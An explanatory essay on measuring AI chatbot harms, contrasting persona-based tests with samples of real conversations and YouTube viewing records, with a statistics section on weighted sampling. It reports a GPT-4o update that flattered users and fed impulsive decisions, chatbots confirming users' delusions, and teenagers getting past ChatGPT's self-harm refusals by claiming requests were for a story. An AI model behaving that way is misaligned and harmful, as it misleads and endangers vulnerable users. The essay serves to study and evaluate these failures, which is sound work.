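Break reminders are a clearer example. On the day the Institute published its assessment, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), in nearly half of the teenage conversations in which a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. The Institute saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. It saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts divided among several chats. Reminders could therefore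 be effective and still reach few of the teenagers who need them, since OpenAI measured what users did after a reminder and the Institute measured how often reminders appeared.

OpenAI's figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison group, because some of those teenagers would have stopped within five minutes without the reminder. Withholding it from a random group would show how many. The averages in the report also provide little information about heavy users. Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and less than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, but that could still be nearly 20,000 in every million.

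The two sides sometimes agreed about what happened but disagreed about whether it was a failure. The Institute found that a teenager can leave parent-set Study Hours by deleting a prefix from a message, and OpenAI confirmed to Fried that this is intentional. More data can't resolve this disagreement because it is about what the control is for. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), so the dispute is not simply between a company and a hostile critic.

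### WildChat and Petri, June 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI's Sheahan and Carroll compared two rankings of AI models that they expected to measure rather different things. For the first, 15 models from four companies answered 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained any misaligned behavior, without a list of behaviors to look for. The second ranking came from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which generates multi-turn conversations designed to provoke deception, resistance to oversight and other high-stakes misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll took the Petri scores from a chart published that January and inferred the names of unlabeled models from their release dates.

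Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The correlation between their positions was 0.973, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models were in the same order. The rankings therefore differed only in the order of three neighboring models. One of the three was two places higher in one ranking than in the other, and the remaining two were each one place lower.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the two methods agree and say they don't know which is correct. Ordinary conversations may contain a broad signal of a model's safety that also predicts its behavior when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, complying too readily or refusing badly, in which case the methods agree because both measure general quality. They call the second explanation more cautious. If it is correct, the agreement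 provides little evidence about whether WildChat can detect rare and dangerous behavior.

The sample size somewhat supports the cautious explanation. With 10,000 prompts, the evaluators could easily have missed any failure rarer than about 0.03%, so the WildChat ranking must mainly reflect fairly common failures. That doesn't rule out the first explanation, because a model's common failures might predict its rare ones.

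Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. Both methods showed models improving over time, and two measures on which newer models score better will produce similar rankings even if they have little else in common. A fairer test would compare models released within a few months of each other. Ranking the models separately on Petri's most serious behaviors, such as evading oversight, would also show whether the WildChat ranking still matched.

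The judge may also have favored OpenAI models, since it was one itself. Replacing it with o3, an older OpenAI model, hardly changed the order of the 15 models, but both judges could share that bias, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

Even if the agreement is real, it is only about the order of the models. Two tests can rank models identically while one produces failure rates a hundred times higher than the other. Someone choosing between chatbots might reasonably use either ranking, but couldn't learn from it how many people a given model will harm, or whether the best-ranked model is safe enough for a particular user.

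### The flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post the company published that May, described the results of each check it had run before the release.

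OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their responses with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before release said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tested for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

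The A/B test was the closest thing to a population-representative evaluation, and it was probably right that users liked the new model. But OpenAI also needed to know whether the model was good for users, and a larger sample would only have measured their approval more precisely. The training had a similar problem. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that this had helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

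The expert testers are only a rough counterpart to a persona-based test, because they didn't play assigned users in planned scenarios or produce a failure rate that OpenAI could weigh against its other results. This made their warning easy to overrule. A test using a persona who announced a reckless plan and asked for encouragement might well have exposed the problem before release, and the difference between the old and new models would have been hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

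Sampling could also have exposed the flattery. OpenAI already had the new model's replies to users in its A/B test, and the behavior was common enough for the public to notice within days. A judge asked to look for flattery would probably have found it by comparing a few thousand of those replies with the old model's. The lack of any standard by which an agreeable reply could fail mattered more than the choice of people or conversations.

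OpenAI has since developed a way to search real conversations without a fixed list of failures, but it may have a similar weakness. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes AI judges that look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then work out whether ChatGPT was to blame. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one scenario that few testers would have thought of, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows when the user may have wanted to clear only certain cells, and the user complained of losing all their data.

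The judges sometimes find problems that users haven't noticed, so the method doesn't depend on complaints. But it does start from a decline in mood, so it could miss a user who is told that a bad idea is brilliant, since that user may leave happy. Sheahan doesn't report testing the method on the April 2025 update.

### Delusion and self-harm in long conversations, 2023–2026

The first public evidence that long conversations with chatbots could end in serious harm came from individual cases. In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after about six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. That August, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no confirmed cases, so he illustrated the warning with imagined ones, somewhat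 like personas that nobody had yet used in a test. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters.

Researchers had studied real conversations at scale before the reports of delusion became widespread. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a study that combined automated analysis of almost 40 million ChatGPT interactions with a four-week experiment involving nearly 1,000 people. They found emotional use of ChatGPT was rare overall and concentrated in a small group of heavy users. But their classifiers measured signs such as loneliness and dependence, not delusions, so they couldn't have revealed the problem even with a very large sample.

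It was journalists who raised the problem of chatbots reinforcing delusions. In May 2025, Rolling Stone described people whose partners and relatives had come to believe, through conversations with ChatGPT, that they had a spiritual mission. In June, The New York Times described a man whom ChatGPT had encouraged to believe he was living in a simulated reality. These reports showed how a delusion could develop over days or weeks as the chatbot agreed at each step, which a test of single replies would miss. They couldn't show how often this happened, or how many of the people involved would have become ill anyway.

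The best-known test with invented users was the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend*, published in early August. PBS reported that its researchers had easily got around ChatGPT's refusals with simple excuses. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. According to The New York Times, he had learned to get around the safeguards by saying that his requests were for a story. The public learned about this kind of loophole from the invented conversations about three weeks before the lawsuit showed that a teenager had already used it.

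Raine's conversations also show a weakness in counting referrals. Consumer Reports notes that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to resources such as the national suicide hotline over several months. An evaluator who scored each reply separately on whether it named a hotline would have recorded many successes. The hotline figures on both sides of the ChatGPT for Teens dispute have the same weakness. A referral can be necessary but not sufficient, and neither side measured whether anyone followed one.

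OpenAI acknowledged in response to the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. On October 23, 2025, Common Sense Media published an assessment of ChatGPT that reached much the same conclusion and added that the chatbot doesn't always detect when a teenager is at risk. Four days later, OpenAI released its first estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent each week, which Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* summarizes. The estimates allowed outsiders to judge for the first time how many ChatGPT users might be at risk, though not how many of them ChatGPT had harmed.

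OpenAI published test results with the estimates. It had built a set of long, difficult conversations based on real situations, choosing ones in which models were likely to fail. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that the company estimated its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in these conversations. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Common Sense Media's finding, since OpenAI was describing a newly updated model and the watchdog had tested an earlier version.

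It also matters whether the 95% refers to replies or conversations. If 5% of replies fail, and the failures are independent, a conversation with 20 such replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one failure. That is much worse than 5% of conversations failing.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 14, 2025) extended the persona tests to more conditions and more companies. It found that chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, which fits OpenAI's results. But it also reported systematic failures with anxiety, depression, ADHD, eating disorders, mania and psychosis in tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, which used teenage accounts where available. This suggests that companies had worked hardest on the most visible danger.

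In January 2026, Anthropic researchers published the first large study of how a chatbot contributes to distorted beliefs in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and co-authors, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for *disempowerment*, meaning that a conversation left someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Since they couldn't see what happened to people afterward, they mostly had a model rate the potential for these outcomes.

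Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations, compared with about one in 2,100 for value judgments and about one in 6,000 for actions. In the worst cases, Claude enthusiastically confirmed users' stories of persecution or beliefs that they had a special identity. In others, it wrote personal messages that people appeared to send word for word.

Anthropic's rate of one in 1,300 conversations, or about 0.08%, is only coincidentally close to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. OpenAI counted people who showed such signs, regardless of how well ChatGPT responded, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs, whether or not the person was ill.

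The study also helps explain why OpenAI's A/B test was so misleading. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. When there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's advice or value judgments, ratings tended to be lower than usual, which suggests regret. But people who seemed to have acted on distorted beliefs still rated their conversations favorably. Asking users whether they are satisfied is therefore least likely to reveal a problem when they have come to believe something false.

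The researchers found that severe and moderate cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But that trend comes from conversations users chose to rate, so a change in who gives feedback could explain some of it. The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately, so a delusion that grew over 30 chats might look only mildly worrying in each one.

Later persona-based tests have examined how the danger develops within a conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues, for example, tracked chatbots' behavior toward manic or psychotic users from turn to turn and compared it with their behavior toward other users. But even the longest of these tests covers far less time than the weeks or months described in the early news reports. To study harm over such long periods, a company would have to follow the same consenting users across all their conversations, with someone ready to intervene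 if a user was in danger.

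## What did fake accounts and real viewing records show about YouTube?

Researchers have already followed consenting people for months to learn whether an older AI system, YouTube's video recommender, leads viewers to extreme political material. Test accounts that followed its suggestions came across such material fairly often. In records of real viewing, however, few people watched much of it, and most of the views came from subscribers to channels that published it. Both results are probably right, because the test accounts measured what YouTube offered rather than what people watched.

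In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Early research mostly supported this view. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) found that six of the seven studies it covered on extremist content implicated YouTube's recommendation system.

### Accounts that follow every suggestion

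In a typical audit, researchers give a test account a viewing history for the recommender to use, then have the account follow recommendations by a fixed rule. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 such accounts. The researchers assigned each account one of five political positions, from very left to very right, and had it watch 100 videos from that position for 30 seconds each. Their software recorded the account's homepage, then opened one of those videos and kept playing whatever YouTube listed as "up next", for up to 20 steps.

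The first video on the homepage matched the account's position 58.0% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% for very-right ones. Following the recommendations made the videos only slightly more extreme. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average for very-right accounts rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classified as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. The share of recommendations from these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of accounts encountered at least one listed channel. The last figure is much higher because each account received many recommendations. Training made only a modest difference, with 40% of very-right accounts encountering a listed channel compared with 32% of centrist ones. The lists were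 broad and included channels labeled "Socialist" or "ReligiousConservative" as well as white nationalists and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory.

The large number of accounts makes these figures precise but can't correct for an unrealistic design. Haroon and colleagues saw signs of right-wing bias in the recommendations, while *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reached the opposite conclusion with 360 accounts. Chandio, Pirwani Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, found that several choices auditors make when setting up accounts affect what YouTube recommends. Leaving out the viewing history is one obvious risk. *Exploring YouTube’s Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* compared real users who searched for antivaccine videos with browsers that had no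 history. The real users received fewer irrelevant videos and more that favored vaccines.

### What people watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans on a panel run by the research company Nielsen. The records covered desktop computers from January 2016 to December 2019 and included more than 21 million video views. In a typical month, about 0.05% of the panel watched mainly far-right channels when they watched political videos. That group did not grow over the four years, but the far-right share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%.

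Far-right videos don't seem to have depended unusually heavily on recommendations. Another YouTube video came immediately before 36% of far-right views, and the YouTube homepage, which also shows recommendations, came before another 8%, so the recommender could have prompted roughly 44%. Outside websites came before 41%. The share that the recommender could have prompted was about 51% for mainstream left-leaning channels and 41% for centrist ones. If recommendations were driving far-right viewing, people should also have watched more of these videos as a session went on, but the videos were no more common later in a session or in longer sessions.

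These records show what people watched but not the recommendations they ignored. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, used a browser extension to record both from July to December 2020. They weighted their 1,181 American participants to resemble the adult population. Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. In a sample of this size, 0.6% is about seven people, so the exact figure is uncertain.

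People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of the views of such channels. Those who had expressed more hostility toward women in a 2018 survey also tended to watch more of these videos in 2020. Chen and colleagues then looked for "rabbit holes", in which a recommendation takes someone to more extreme material than they had sought. They applied four conditions one after another, to extremist channels and to milder "alternative" ones that try to legitimize discredited views:

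| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer didn't subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One visit in 10,000 is a small share, but 3% of American adults would be more than seven million people in less than half a year. Most of them may have watched one video and stopped there. Chen and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, partly because outside researchers struggle to recruit heavy viewers of fringe material.

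Data from the extension also confirmed that YouTube recommends plenty of extreme material to people already watching it. On pages showing a video from an extremist channel, 41.1% of recommendations were for other extremist channels. Recommendations for extremist channels were very rare on pages showing mainstream news or nonpolitical videos.

### Why the answers differ

A recommendation affects what someone watches only if they follow it, so the same recommendations can have very different results. Suppose that 2.5% of recommended videos are extreme. If a test account follows recommendations regardless of content, extreme videos will make up 2.5% of what it watches. If an ordinary viewer is a tenth as likely to pick an extreme video as any other, extreme videos will make up about 0.26% of what they pick. For a viewer who is 20 times as likely to pick one, the share will be 34%. These viewer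 preferences are invented for illustration.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) tested this explanation in a simulation. The recommender suggested videos that users with similar histories had watched, and far-left and far-right videos appealed to only a few users. When simulated users picked recommendations at random, the results matched those of typical YouTube audits. For users who began with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. But when users followed their own tastes, they watched extreme videos less than if they had chosen from the whole catalog.

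The effect comes from a topic's narrow appeal, not its politics, so it could also apply to videos on other niche topics, such as Japanese carpentry. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used one set of assumptions and compared their result to an existence proof. The result shows that the findings from fake accounts and from real viewing records could both be correct, but not that YouTube works this way.

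Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that audits are of limited use for measuring how common radicalization is unless they model people's choices. That seems right, but the audits still show what YouTube would play for someone who keeps watching. A viewer who leaves autoplay on, letting YouTube start each new video, behaves much like a test account.

### Starting from a real person's history

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined test accounts with real viewing records to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's. The researchers chose 125 people from a newer Nielsen panel and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels, who were rare in the panel. For each person, four accounts watched the same 60 videos the person had watched, in the same order, so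 that YouTube had the same information about all four.

Then the accounts diverged. One, the control, watched the next 60 videos from the person's real history. The other three ignored that history and followed a rule. One always took the top recommendation beside the current video, one picked at random from that sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers calculated

estimated preference = partisanship of the videos the person chose − partisanship of the videos a rule-following account watched.

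A positive difference means the person watched more partisan material than the recommender alone would have supplied. The difference was positive on average for all three rules. It was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels, so the recommendations were more moderate than what those heavy viewers chose themselves.

A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's viewing changes. Accounts with a far-right history switched to videos that a moderate viewer had watched. Far-right recommendations largely disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a small share remained on the homepage even after 90.

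The subtraction doesn't completely remove the recommender's influence, because the control account replays what a real person watched, and that person may have found some of those videos through recommendations. The study therefore shows what happens when someone relies entirely on the recommender instead of making their own choices, but not what the person would have watched without recommendations. The accounts also replayed months of viewing in two or three days, which might have changed how YouTube responded.

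Researchers can also separate the two influences by controlling what real people click. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, recruited 1,639 Americans to use their own accounts. Some clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second one. Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than others when participants chose freely, but the difference disappeared when everyone followed a rule. Recommendations closely resembled the current video, and earlier videos soon stopped affecting them. On average, recommendations became narrower and moved toward moderately conservative material, whatever the viewer's party, but did not become steadily more extreme.

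An average can hide a few bad cases on YouTube, as it can with chatbots. *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, an earlier Brookings analysis by the same team, found that 14 of 527 people who picked videos by a fixed rule ended up with recommendations that were both very narrow and more extreme than 95% of all those in the study. Because these people were following a rule, their tastes that day can't explain the result, though their earlier viewing might.

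### The YouTube that no longer exists

In 2019, YouTube changed its recommender to suggest less of what it calls borderline content, and later said the changes had halved the time people spent watching such content through recommendations. Chen and colleagues studied YouTube use in 2020, so the low rate of rabbit holes they found is weak evidence about 2017. Some of the subscribers may have discovered extremist channels through the old recommender. If so, they would appear in records that begin in 2020 as people who already wanted this material, even though YouTube had helped create the demand.

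Using the 2018 survey doesn't solve the problem, because participants could have been watching recommended videos for years before they answered it. The panel records from 2016 to 2019 cover the older system and are evidence against a large, general drift toward the far right. But they don't include the recommendations people saw, and serious effects on a small group might not show up in the averages. Researchers can no longer check for these effects by running test accounts on the old system.

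Results from test accounts also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of TikTok were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. The study by Brown and colleagues came out in June 2026 but describes recommendations from the fall of 2020.

### Newer work

Recent studies have focused more on whether videos change people's views, which neither test accounts nor viewing records can show by themselves. The experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) altered real people's recommendations and found little short-term effect on their political attitudes. Years of exposure could still have an effect that a short experiment would miss.

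Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, followed people for longer. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the year between. The surveys asked about support for illegal or violent action on issues such as abortion and immigration. Among participants with enough viewing data, 52 had become markedly more extreme and 286 had changed little. The videos the first group watched contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance.

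This could mean that angry videos make people more extreme or that people who were becoming angrier sought them out. The timing doesn't clearly favor the first explanation, since the first group's exposure to angry language fell by about 31% between the first and last quarters of the year. The differences are also less certain than they appear, because the statistical tests treated thousands of resampled videos from only 52 people as separate observations.

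Test accounts have changed too, and some audits now look beyond American politics. Researchers ran the accounts for *Empire Amplifier* (2026) on computers in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) describes accounts that read news articles on other websites before returning to YouTube, to see whether outside browsing affects its recommendations. Some audits still use older designs. The accounts in *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign, had no viewing history and let autoplay choose four videos in a row.

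The largest change is that a language model can now choose what a test account does. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 such accounts on the social network X in November 2024. They based 14 personas on census and political survey data, and a model playing each persona decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Accounts with the same persona differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see. On average, changing these details had almost no effect on the posts X showed, but it did change what some personas saw, in directions that varied by persona.

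In this design, a model chooses which posts the accounts like, which is closer to real choice than blind obedience. Morosini and colleagues argue that the model's biases cancel out when they compare accounts with the same persona. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of a stated age or gender, but it doesn't help estimate what real people see, because a model that likes too many political posts will train the feed to show more of them. To check, researchers could show the same posts to people who match the personas and compare their likes with the model's.

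## How can personas and population samples be combined?

Evaluators can use personas to discover ways a system fails, then use a population sample to estimate how often each occurs. They can also use personas to study a problem that first appeared in real conversations. Within a population sample, weighting lets them look closely at a small group without distorting the overall rate. But weighting works only for people or conversations chosen at random, so it can't turn results from invented personas into an estimate for real users.

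### From a persona to a rate

In the first stage of a two-stage design, testers choose personas they have reason to worry about. Juneja and Lomidze, for example, limited their testing to five kinds of user because testing every kind was infeasible. When the system fails, testers vary the details until they know what triggers the failure. In the second stage, evaluators look for that trigger in a random sample of real conversations and judge how the system responded.

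A study of an assistant for drivers shows how the first stage can isolate a trigger. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each of 50 personas. One volunteered its travel preferences, and the other gave them only when asked. When a persona canceled a stop, the assistant satisfied the first version's preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often, depending on which of three models played the user. The two versions were otherwise the same, so the assistant probably did worse with the second because it didn't ask about its preferences. How much this matters depends on how many real drivers don't volunteer their preferences, and measuring that requires a sample of drivers.

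Replika's failures can illustrate the second stage. The app gave harmful replies 46.9% of the time when depressed personas wanted to withdraw from other people, so the trigger might be a user who plans to cut off all contact. Suppose evaluators find this trigger in 200 of 100,000 random conversations with some chatbot, and the chatbot responds harmfully in 30 of those 200. The trigger's prevalence is then 0.2% and the conditional failure rate is 15%, which gives 300 harmful conversations per million, with a 95% range of about 200 to 430. Using the persona rate of 46.9% instead of the 15% from real conversations would have given about 940.

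*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends a shortcut much like that last calculation, multiplying a model's failure rate on a benchmark by the prevalence of the same kind of request in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 4.9% of its hateful or toxic ones. Such requests made up 0.05% and 0.14% of WildChat, respectively. The products are about 11 and 69 per million requests, so a twofold difference on the benchmark becomes a sixfold difference in estimated exposure. This is useful for setting priorities, but it assumes that the benchmark's prompts are about as hard as real users' prompts.

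OpenAI's October 2025 results show why that assumption is risky. An update to GPT-5 reduced undesired replies on the company's sets of difficult conversations by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for suicide and self-harm, and 94% for emotional reliance. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated reductions of 65%, 65% and about 80%, respectively. The two figures are close for suicide and self-harm but not for the other topics, so a correction learned on one topic may not work on another. Judging real replies in the second stage avoids this problem.

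The second stage counts only failures that involve the trigger the personas revealed. Evaluators still need a sample of ordinary traffic to find other failures, and neither sample helps with failures too rare to appear in it.

### From real conversations to personas

The reverse approach starts with a sample of real use. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic randomly sampled one million conversations and kept one for each of about 639,000 users. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier labeled Claude sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because many more people asked about them than about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and, with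 their higher rate of sycophancy, about a third of the sycophantic ones.

The sample also suggested that pushback from users triggers sycophancy. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others, and users pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic invented scenarios based on the ways people push back and used those scenarios to train new models. It then gave the new models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Because these were hard cases, the rate in ordinary conversations may not have halved. Another random sample would show whether it had.

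Personas can also provide comparisons that real conversations can't, such as how an AI responds to the same distressed person with and without a delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines about 391,000 messages from the chats of 19 people, many of whom came to believe in pseudoscientific theories or discussed whether the AI was sentient. Researchers can't rerun those chats with the delusion removed and the person and their distress unchanged.

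In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) took recurring vulnerabilities, triggers and patterns of escalation from 40 real case reports and had a language model write 30 personas from them. Each persona had two versions whose distress grew in the same way over 16 turns, but only one version held a delusional belief. In 4,200 conversations, six chatbots recognized distress about equally often in both versions, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the delusional version to help.

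Under the standard instructions, three smaller open models at least partly confirmed the delusion in 53% to 61% of replies, compared with under 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Telling models to assess the user's distress before replying didn't solve the problem. The trigger to look for in real traffic is therefore distress expressed through a delusion. Searching for distress alone wouldn't separate these cases from others.

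Evaluators could combine the two methods within one conversation. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) creates training data by taking existing conversations, some of them from WildChat, and having a model rewrite the user's messages in an invented persona's style while keeping the request. Applied to a random sample of real requests, the same method could show whether a chatbot gives worse answers to people who make many typing mistakes. About one in four of the paper's rewritten messages added, dropped or changed part of the request, so evaluators would have to remove such messages before attributing worse answers to the style.

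### Weighting a sample

A random sample may contain very few of the people most at risk. In the earlier example, vulnerable users account for 2% of conversations and the chatbot fails them 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. If evaluators sample 1,000 conversations in proportion to group size, only 20 will involve vulnerable users, and evaluators can expect the chatbot to fail in about two of those. The standard error of that group's failure rate is 6.7 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be 0% or 20%.

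Evaluators can instead treat each group as a stratum, take 500 conversations from each, and correct for the imbalance afterward. Simply pooling the results would give a failure rate of about 5%, which is 17 times too high. The correct estimate weights each group's rate by its share of the population:

overall failure rate = sum over groups of (population share × failure rate in that group's sample).

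Here that is 2% × 10% + 98% × 0.1% = 0.298%, on average. The standard error is

√[sum over groups of (population share² × failure rate × (1 − failure rate) ÷ conversations sampled)].

| How the 1,000 conversations are divided | Vulnerable | Ordinary | Standard error, vulnerable rate | Standard error, overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to group size | 20 | 980 | 6.7 points | 0.17 points |
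| Equally | 500 | 500 | 1.3 points | 0.14 points |
| For the most precise overall rate | 162 | 838 | 2.4 points | 0.12 points |

The equal split makes both estimates more precise. The last row uses a rule that *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to Jerzy Neyman in 1934. Each group's share of the sample is proportional to its population share multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, which for a failure rate p is √(p(1 − p)). This gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate, but an equal split is better for evaluators who mainly want to know how the chatbot treats vulnerable users. The rule also requires a rough idea of each group's failure rate, so evaluators need to run a pilot sample or adjust the split as results come in.

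In the example, Neyman's rule reduces the expected squared error by 54% compared with simple random sampling. A gain this large depends on the groups being very different. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) tested several rules on general-knowledge questions divided into five groups. An approximation of Neyman's rule reduced the squared error by about 16%, while equal and proportional splits each reduced it by about 9%.

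The equal split also has a weakness that the standard error does not show. For every million conversations, each sampled conversation with a vulnerable user represents 40, and each with an ordinary user represents 1,960. The 50 failures expected among vulnerable users therefore add 2,000 per million to the estimate, but a single failure among ordinary users adds almost as much. There is a 61% chance that the sample contains no failures among ordinary users, which would leave the estimate at about 0.2%. One such failure would raise it to about 0.4%. The true rate of 0.298% lies between these estimates, so evaluators should publish the number of failures in each group as well as the total.

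All of this assumes that evaluators can tell which conversations involve vulnerable users, but in practice they would rely on a classifier that makes mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles a similar problem. The company estimates daily what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. Posts with many views or a high risk score are more likely to enter the sample, but every post has some chance, and each selected post counts in inverse proportion to that chance. A poor risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Evaluators of a chatbot could do the same, as long as they also sampled conversations that looked harmless.

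Weighting doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Dobi and colleagues use a correction that requires two facts about the judge, the share of real violations it catches (r) and the share of acceptable posts it wrongly flags (f):

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f).

If a judge caught 90% of the chatbot's failures and wrongly flagged 0.1% of its good replies, the measured failure rate would be 0.37% instead of the true 0.298%. The correction recovers the true rate if people have checked enough of the judge's decisions to estimate r and f. They should check a random part of the same sample, because a judge may make more mistakes on risky cases than on ordinary ones.

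### Why weighting doesn't work for invented personas

Weights can correct for oversampling when the relative chances of selection are known. In the equal split, a conversation with a vulnerable user was 49 times as likely to enter the sample as any other, so it counts for one forty-ninth as much. An invented persona cannot be weighted this way because it was not drawn from a list of users, and nobody knows how many people it represents.

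Putting persona results into the formula anyway shifts the estimate by the group's population share multiplied by the difference between the persona failure rate and the real one. Suppose the chatbot fails eight vulnerable personas 30% of the time and real vulnerable users 10% of the time. The estimated failure rate for all users becomes 0.698% instead of 0.298%. More conversations with the same personas would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The estimate can also be too low, since Liu and colleagues found that simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than real ones.

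A small set of personas would give an imprecise result even if evaluators had drawn them at random from real users, because conversations with the same persona tend to go similarly. If each of k personas has m conversations, and the correlation between results for the same persona is ρ, the test is about as precise as one with km ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent conversations. With five personas, 100 conversations each and a correlation of 0.2, the 500 conversations are equivalent to about 24 independent ones, hardly more than the 20 vulnerable users in the proportional sample.

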